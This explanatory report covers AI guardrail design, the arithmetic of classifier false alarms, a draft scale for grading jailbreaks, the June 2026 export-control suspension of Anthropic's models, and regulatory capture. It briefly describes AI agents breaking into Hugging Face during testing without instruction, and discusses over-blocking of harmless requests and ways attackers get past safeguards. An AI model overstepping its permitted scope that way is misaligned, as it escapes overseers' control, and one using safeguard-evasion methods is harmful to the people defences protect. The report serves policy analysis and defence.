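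The shortage of testers affects every route. If CAISI's 40 evaluations by May 2026 all followed the first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two a month. If each of its five partner companies submitted a new model every two months and every review took 30 days, CAISI would need to finish two or three a month, not counting tests of Chinese models or repeat tests of older ones. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that the government had done "no hiring of experts" for its reviews, according to PYMNTS. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that by November officials had asked the centre's staff to also report informally to a White House office.

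## What it means to put guardrails on a general-purpose technology

Tests can show that a model is good at breaking into computers, but someone still has to decide which requests it should refuse. A hospital's security engineer might paste in the code of the appointment system and ask for flaws that an outsider could exploit. A criminal with a stolen copy of the code could send the same request.

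Refusing both would leave the flaw in place for the next attacker to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, acknowledged in February 2026 that companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they limit a model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of where it draws the line. For Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, it sorts requests about hacking into four groups:

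- Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a water system.
- High-risk dual-use requests are part of a security professional's daily work but look just like an attack, such as breaking into a client's network with permission.
- Low-risk dual-use requests usually serve defence. They include finding flaws that other widely available models can already find.
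- Benign requests include fixing known flaws and studying malicious software after an attack.

Fable 5's safety classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large share of the third group as a precaution, and they block the fourth only by mistake.

The engineer's request could belong to either of the middle groups. Anthropic regards it as low-risk if other models can find the flaw and high-risk if only Fable 5 can. The same request can therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule, and says Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, lets all users look for flaws in source code.

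### What each guardrail can reveal about intent

Developers combine several kinds of guardrails because each uses different information about the user. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes safeguards in the model from those in the system around it.

The main safeguard inside the model is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. The model has only the conversation to go on, so it can't verify a user's claim to work for the hospital. A patient attacker can also split a job into small questions that each look harmless and ask them in separate conversations.

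A safety classifier processes the same conversation as the main model and has no extra information about the user. But because it is a separate system, an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training, and the developer can update the classifier after a jailbreak without retraining the main model.

Limits on access draw on information from outside the conversation. A company can check who employs a customer, and a hospital can prove that it owns the appointment system. But a check at sign-up won't reveal what an employee does a year later, or whether someone has stolen the employee's password.

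Monitoring can catch an attacker who splits up a job, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. But it often works too late to prevent the first harm, and it requires the company to keep its customers' data. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looks at the data and not to train models on it. A hospital with strict rules on patient records might still be unable to accept those terms.

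Users have duties under a company's terms of service and under the law. Courts and investigators can learn the most about a user's intent, because they can question people and see what the user did with the AI's answer. But they usually do so after the harm, and only if they can find the person responsible.

These layers depend on each other. Suppose a classifier stops 99 percent of harmful attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If monitoring bans the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But the ban is useful only if accounts are hard to get, because an attacker who can open 20 of them gets 100 attempts again, and the chance returns to 63 percent.

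Small differences in how often safeguards fail can matter a great deal when someone keeps trying. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 50 percent against Astra and 95 percent against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers learn from the attacks.

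### Why a good classifier blocks so many harmless requests

Serious misuse is rare, so most of the requests a classifier blocks are harmless, even if it is very accurate. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will stop 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

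If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, the classifier still blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or ten for every harmful one. For even half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. If a law made companies report every user whose request they blocked, they would therefore report mostly innocent people.

The false alarms also affect some users more than others. A biologist might set off a classifier repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes rarely will. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all users, but at launch they caught most requests about biology and chemistry.

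A developer can also change the balance without improving the classifier. A typical classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. The table shows three invented settings for the same 10 million requests.

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 90 percent, wrongly blocks 0.1 percent | 100 | 10,000 |
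| Middle: catches 99 percent, wrongly blocks 1 percent | 10 | 100,000 |
| Strict: catches 99.9 percent, wrongly blocks 5 percent | 1 | 500,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 9 more harmful requests and blocks 400,000 more harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each harmful request stopped. If each wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time, the strict setting is worthwhile only if the additional harmful requests it stops would each have done more than about $44,000 of damage on average. An attack on a hospital could easily do that much, but most spam wouldn't, so a developer can reasonably be stricter about some dangers than others.

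Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it thinks are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this extra strictness a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* observed that the filters "appear quite sensitive". Later in June, Anthropic added a new classifier to stop a jailbreak that had led the government to act against the model, and the classifier flagged harmless coding requests even more often. The company again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking.

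The margin also limits what a user can get from a weak jailbreak. If a user gets only slightly past the classifier, the model may answer a request that the company blocks only as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead, and the user is told. If a false alarm costs the user 10 cents because the answer is weaker, instead of $1 because there is no answer, the strict setting in the example is worthwhile once the average missed request would do about $4,400 of damage. The arrangement is safe only if the older model's response to the same request can't cause serious harm.

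Most of the evidence that Fable 5's guardrails work comes from Anthropic. The company offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. UK AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief first test. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message hacking requests, even when it used 30 public jailbreak methods. That result is reassuring about attacks by amateurs, but a skilled attacker would use long conversations and new methods.

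A test that counts only harmful answers gives the best score to a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with one that uses common jailbreak methods. Regulators need both measurements, because a target based only on reducing harmful answers would push developers towards the strict row of the table, however much useful work that prevented.

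### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. The public got Fable 5, with all its guardrails. Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against hacking, went to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the ones against hacking.

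The two versions let Anthropic base access on who is asking, which is easier to check than why they are asking. If the hospital is in the programme, its engineer gets a full answer from Mythos 5, while the criminal is limited to Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. But an engineer at a hospital outside the programme is also limited to Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

Vetting customers can also reduce false alarms. At the middle setting, suppose half of the 100,000 wrongly blocked requests come from people the company could vet. If it moves them to the version without safeguards, 50,000 harmless requests get a full answer. If the vetting also lets in a dishonest employee who sends 5 of the harmful requests, about 15 harmful requests get through instead of 10. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the employee can do with the answers, and poor vetting could easily make matters worse.

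Having two versions of one model also complicates the law. A thief who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have the weights of Mythos 5 too, but not the classifiers, which are separate systems. Rules on protecting weights should therefore treat the two versions alike, while rules on what the public can get from a product should distinguish between them, because the public can't use Mythos 5.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

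Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a law that required perfect resistance would ban every capable model. Governments instead need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. When Anthropic raised the problem in June, the industry had no agreed method for doing this. The company proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners.

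The table applies them to two invented cases. In the mild one, a jailbreak gets a model to point out a common mistake in a shop's website that free software would also find. In the severe one, a different jailbreak gets a model to give expert-level help with attacks on many kinds of company network. Both jailbreaks are public and work on the first try.

| Criterion | Question | Mild case | Severe case |
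|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Far enough to help even experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | One | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Very little | Very little |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the method? | Very easily | Very easily |
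| Severity | | None | Critical |

Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops there, so the mild case is at level 0 even though anyone could find and use the method. The severe case gets the top score on every criterion. If only one trusted researcher knew the method, it would score zero for discoverability, and the total would be lower until someone published it.

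A jailbreak's severity can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw would have been serious when no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for severity because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

One drawback of adding up the scores is that very different jailbreaks can get the same total. A jailbreak with 4 points for capability gain, 1 for breadth and none for the other criteria has a total of 5. So does one with 2 points for capability gain and 1 for each of the rest. The first might help an expert cause a disaster, while the second is a moderate problem that more people could exploit. The draft lets evaluators raise the final level if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but it doesn't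 let them lower it.

That rule doesn't stop a developer from choosing low scores to begin with. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he describes developers disputing the severity of outside testers' findings, and agreements that stop the testers from publishing. Anthropic has opened a programme for any security researcher to report a jailbreak of Fable 5. This should help with reporting, but the company still reviews the reports itself. A government that wanted to use the scale to decide whether to act against a model would need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

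Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that software engineers have faced a similar problem for two decades. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A high score means a flaw could do great damage, but it doesn't mean attackers are likely to use it, so engineers developed EPSS to forecast that likelihood separately. Anthropic's draft combines potential damage and ease of use into one number. Separate numbers would be more useful to an official who must decide how strongly and how quickly to respond.

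In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. The resemblance isn't surprising, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and also worked on Anthropic's draft. The system is still a proposal, made by the companies whose products it would grade.

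### Rules for the model, the developer or the use

Rather than relying mainly on guardrails in the model, it may be better to concentrate defences against misuse elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The recipient's email provider is better placed to do so, because it can see that the message went to thousands of strangers and links to a fake bank website.

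Such defences also work whichever model the attacker used, which matters because attackers can choose the model with the weakest guardrails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the safeguards of two leading models held under attack, while those of two others were each broken for under $300. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes society more fragile. They would rather make society better able to absorb attacks and recover from them.

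Regulating uses also has a practical advantage. A medical regulator knows how accurate a drug-dose calculator must be, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that anyone is using it to calculate doses. Many regulators of specific uses already exist.

Others want the government to set standards for the model itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would no longer decide how much protection is enough.

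Hazard levels suit AI models less well than they suit pathogens. A virus is about as dangerous this year as last, but a model's danger changes with the tools it can use and the defences of its targets, so the agencies would have to revise their levels often. Hazard levels are also poorly suited to ordinary fraud, where the harm depends almost entirely on how people use a harmless-looking answer.

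Use-based rules have the most trouble with harms that begin before a model has any customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own hacking tests. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A rule about what customers may do with a model wouldn't have applied.

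A supporter of use-based rules could fairly reply that testing is also a use, and that OpenAI was the user. But a rule for that use would govern how a developer contains an unreleased model, which is what supporters of rules for developers want. Rules for developers can cover a laboratory's security, monitoring and staff as well as its products.

Strengthening defences is also easier against some dangers than others. A hospital can repair its software within days of learning about a flaw, but it can't protect its patients from a new virus that quickly. To defend against biological threats, companies that make DNA can check their customers and orders, which would work whichever model a customer had used. If that check failed, though, the damage could be permanent, so the case for also limiting what models will say about making pathogens is stronger.

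OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that build products on them and the users to secure the systems they control. Governments would also help defenders use advanced AI while defenders still have an advantage over attackers. A developer has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with its customers, but the proposal makes sense because different parties can see different problems. The developer can see an agent escaping from a test, the email provider can see a mass fraud, and the hospital can see that a dose is wrong.

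### Models that anyone can download

Most of these guardrails disappear when a developer releases a model's weights. The classifiers are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The developer can no longer check who uses the model, watch for misuse or ban an account. The model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but someone with modest skills and computing power can undo it with further training.

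A developer can do more before release. It can leave research on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, so that anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must find the research and train the model on it. This is harder for hacking, because a model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack software. The developer can also test the model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version attackers will use, and withhold the weights if the model proves too dangerous.

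Governments could also regulate the companies that host open-weight models. The largest models need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could run classifiers and keep records as Anthropic does. OpenAI's proposal would give these companies security duties. These measures would make casual misuse harder, but a determined attacker could still rent computers and run the model privately.

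Another option is to hold the developer strictly liable for harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this could curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for harm caused by strangers it can't monitor or stop. That may be a good reason not to publish the most dangerous models, but it could also discourage harmless releases that let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, or let researchers study a model without asking its developer for permission.

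Closed models can also help create open ones. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy its models' abilities this way. A competitor could release the copy without guardrails, so Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier to detect such attempts.

Open-weight developers are catching up even if nobody copies a closed model. UK AISI thinks open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. If hospitals need a year to repair the flaws that a leading model can find, that lag gives them between a third and a little over half of the time they need.

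## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. The government used export controls, which normally restrict what American companies send abroad, to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them.

### From release to withdrawal

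Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, a claim that comes only from Anthropic's side. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear that they would treat the launch as the first test of Executive Order 14409, the week-old order on voluntary testing.

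Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later quarrel over who could use Mythos. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the telecommunications company's access when asked. But *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

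The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a call about something else, while a source for Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

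The White House and people close to Anthropic give different accounts of the next day. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, and that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. People close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything. In Politico's account, which falls somewhere in between, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw the model.

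Anthropic said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had blocked Americans as well. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5.

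### A recall through export law

Lutnick said he was concerned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" might use the models, according to a copy of the letter reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic says officials didn't mention this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

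The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The department can issue such a letter quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). But a private letter gives other developers no published rule to follow.

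Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had also advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Fable 5 users likewise send questions and get answers without receiving the model.

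Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds one possible government reply unconvincing, namely that access is enough for foreign laboratories to copy a model through distillation. The department's own rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs as an export, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited also concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

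Even if the order was lawful, the department had no procedure designed for recalling an AI model. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A statute could have set the conditions for lifting such an order in advance. Anthropic wants a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe releases. The EU's rules for interim orders at least state what the European Commission must find before issuing one.

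### How bad the bypass was

Officials could use Anthropic's own warnings against it. The company had judged the unguarded model too dangerous for the public. As Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out, the public version, Fable 5, might carry the same danger if its guardrails were easy to get around. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

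Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked no unusual capabilities. In its tests, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code for exploiting the single flaw. These results come only from Anthropic.

The company also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She agreed with Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers had used only flaws already public or planted by the researchers themselves. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model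 worse at repairing software. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but her point about repairs doesn't depend on the company's data.

More than 100 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), though Reuters counted more than 80. The signers called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models but weak evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris said the colleagues who signed it had not yet read Amazon's report.

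Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is also less decisive than it looks, because known and planted flaws may be easy enough for both strong and weak models to find. If so, the results would look the same whether the bypass opened up only routine work or everything Mythos 5 can do. A better test would try the bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities at that level, but the results it describes all concern the flaws in Amazon's report.

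The industry had no agreed scale for settling the argument. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass would rank at the lowest level of the scale the company later drafted. An official who believed the bypass unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities would have given it a high score on the same scale. The two sides needed to agree on both the scale and who would do the measuring.

This helps explain why testing before the launch didn't prevent the clash. Anthropic had warned that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but apparently it and the government hadn't agreed on what to do when someone did. A government also doesn't commit itself to anything by not objecting to a launch date. Officials in the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary's office ordered the withdrawal, and they could reach a different view from the government's testers.

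### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but that the two sides were said to be working on a deal by Thursday.

On 26 June Lutnick let the "trusted partners" on a list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

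By then Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99 percent figure covers only that technique, and a skilled attacker would look for variations. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called the classifier's extra false alarms "friendly fire" and predicted that other American developers would make their own guardrails too sensitive to avoid similar treatment.

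Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though no one else has reported this verdict. If the report is accurate, the government's own testing centre thought highly of the safeguards on the version that the government forced off the market.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help.
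- It will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test its fixes, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse.
- It will provide dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so not all of it was a concession. Lutnick's version was shorter and tougher. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. If Anthropic broke these commitments, the department could bring the controls back, so the company risked losing the right to sell its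 best models as well as its reputation.

### OpenAI's limited release

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three new models, but held back its general release. OpenAI said it had shown the government the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the models to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

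Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing would be risky. The 13-day delay before the public release was still easier on customers than Anthropic's recall, because nobody yet depended on the new model.

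### Cooperation or pressure

The sequence of events suggests that joint technical work ended the dispute, but one case can't show whether the government would have settled without it. Engineers met officials, Anthropic built a new classifier, CAISI tested it, and Lutnick lifted the controls, citing close work with the company. Over the same weeks, the government also faced a lawsuit, questions from Congress, the security experts' protest and complaints from allied countries, any of which could have given it a reason to settle. The classifier also doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 came back first, since Anthropic built it for Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

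Pressure may also have achieved what cooperation alone had not. Weeks of joint testing before the launch hadn't produced the new classifier, but Anthropic built it within 18 days of the order. Kessler seemed to see the threat as useful. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

However, developers also fix flaws without being threatened, as OpenAI did with the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. This may be because OpenAI agreed the flaws mattered, while Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor. If so, pressure is most useful when a developer wrongly dismisses a danger, and does the most harm when the government sees a danger that isn't there. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about the bypass, the government's pressure led to protection against routine repair work, and programmers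 are getting false alarms as a result.

Pressure may also make later cooperation harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Kessler's threat, however, makes it riskier for them to refuse to cooperate. A company could respond to both by submitting its models for testing while volunteering as little as possible about their weaknesses.

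## How companies can influence the rules that bind them

When the government let Anthropic's models return in the summer of 2026, the company promised official testers earlier access, computing power and help from its staff. This should improve the tests, but it also makes officials more dependent on a company they may one day have to act against. That dependence could lead to regulatory capture, in which officials put an industry's interests ahead of the public's.

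### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that Dickinson cites when arguing against new technology laws. In Stigler's account, companies seek out regulation, often because it can keep competitors out of their market.

Companies can influence the rules that bind them because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule makes it harder to start an AI company. Each year, five existing developers gain $30 million each, and 100 million users pay $2 more each. The companies gain $150 million and the users lose $200 million, so society is $50 million worse off. But each company can afford a team of lobbyists to defend its $30 million, while hardly any user will give up an afternoon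 to save $2. Five companies can also agree fairly easily on how to split the cost of lobbying.

The same arithmetic applies to a good rule that companies dislike. If a safety requirement costs each developer $30 million and is worth $2 to each user, society gains $50 million, but each developer still has far more reason to oppose it than each user has to support it.

Stigler's theory doesn't fully explain why a legislature would let its own agency serve an industry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole offered an answer in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), which models a legislature, an agency and a firm. In a simplified version, the legislature pays the firm $100 million for a service that costs the firm $60 million to provide. The legislature can't see the true cost, so the firm keeps the extra $40 million. If the agency discovers the true cost and reports it, the firm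 loses that $40 million, so the firm would offer the agency favours worth up to that much, perhaps including a future job, to keep quiet. The firm would have no reason to offer these favours if the legislature already knew the cost.

Industry influence in this model therefore depends on private information, and frontier developers have a lot of it. A tester who finds a serious flaw in an unreleased AI system knows something the developer may want to keep quiet and the legislature can't easily find out. Laffont and Tirole also concluded that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping legislators uninformed. If so, secret test results deserve more suspicion than a company's public campaign for or against a bill.

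Officials who learn about AI mainly from its developers may come to share the developers' view of which risks matter, even without bribes or bad intentions. Scholars call this cultural capture, and some have used the idea to explain lax regulation of banks. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts about it in early 2024. None thought regulators identified with the AI industry in this way. But in 7 of the 17 interviews, experts worried about the industry's status, including politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

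### How to tell capture from influence

Companies influence nearly every technical rule, and often they should. An engineer who tells an agency that its proposed test can't detect the intended danger has influenced policy for the better. To show regulatory capture, a critic needs evidence that industry moved a rule away from the public interest and benefited from the change. Successive drafts can show what changed, and meeting records can help show who asked for it. The critic also has to estimate how the change affected the public.

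The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching a company's wishes does not prove that the company captured the regulator. The company may have asked for something sensible, or for something officials already planned to do. A bad rule doesn't prove capture either, because officials can make mistakes without industry influence.

The public interest is the hardest part to establish. When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, their interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal did in more than 7. Two people could agree on every fact about a rule and still disagree about whether it reflects regulatory capture, because one cares more about innovation and the other about safety.

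### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, senior European Commission members held 77 percent of their registered meetings about AI with industry. These figures measure access to officials but not how much industry changed the rules, because company lobbyists sometimes work against each other and one meeting with the right official can matter more than fifty with the wrong ones.

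Trade associations lobby too, and one interviewee said they generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support a rule in public while its association fights it. Associations can also make officials think a whole industry agrees, when a few large members may have decided the position.

The industry has funded both sides of the debate over AI rules in elections, though not equally. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its enthusiasm for technology. One of the interviewed experts said many politicians took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. For the 2026 midterm elections, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It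 opposes strict state rules on AI and favours light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

The larger sum doesn't seem to have produced a favorable result. Rowe (2026) reports in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that Democrats won sweeping victories in November, and that the White House then cancelled a technology panel that included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The article's headline described the results as "anti-AI". But voters had many other reasons for their choices, so the outcome is weak evidence of what the money achieved in particular races. Election money can also influence legislation long before anyone votes, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent.

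### Drafts, computers, jobs and grants

Companies sometimes write the first draft of the rules themselves. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the White House Accord of September 2026 at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. A voluntary accord needs the companies' agreement, so it is natural that they helped shape it. But whoever writes the first draft decides what it leaves out, and later negotiators tend to argue about its wording.

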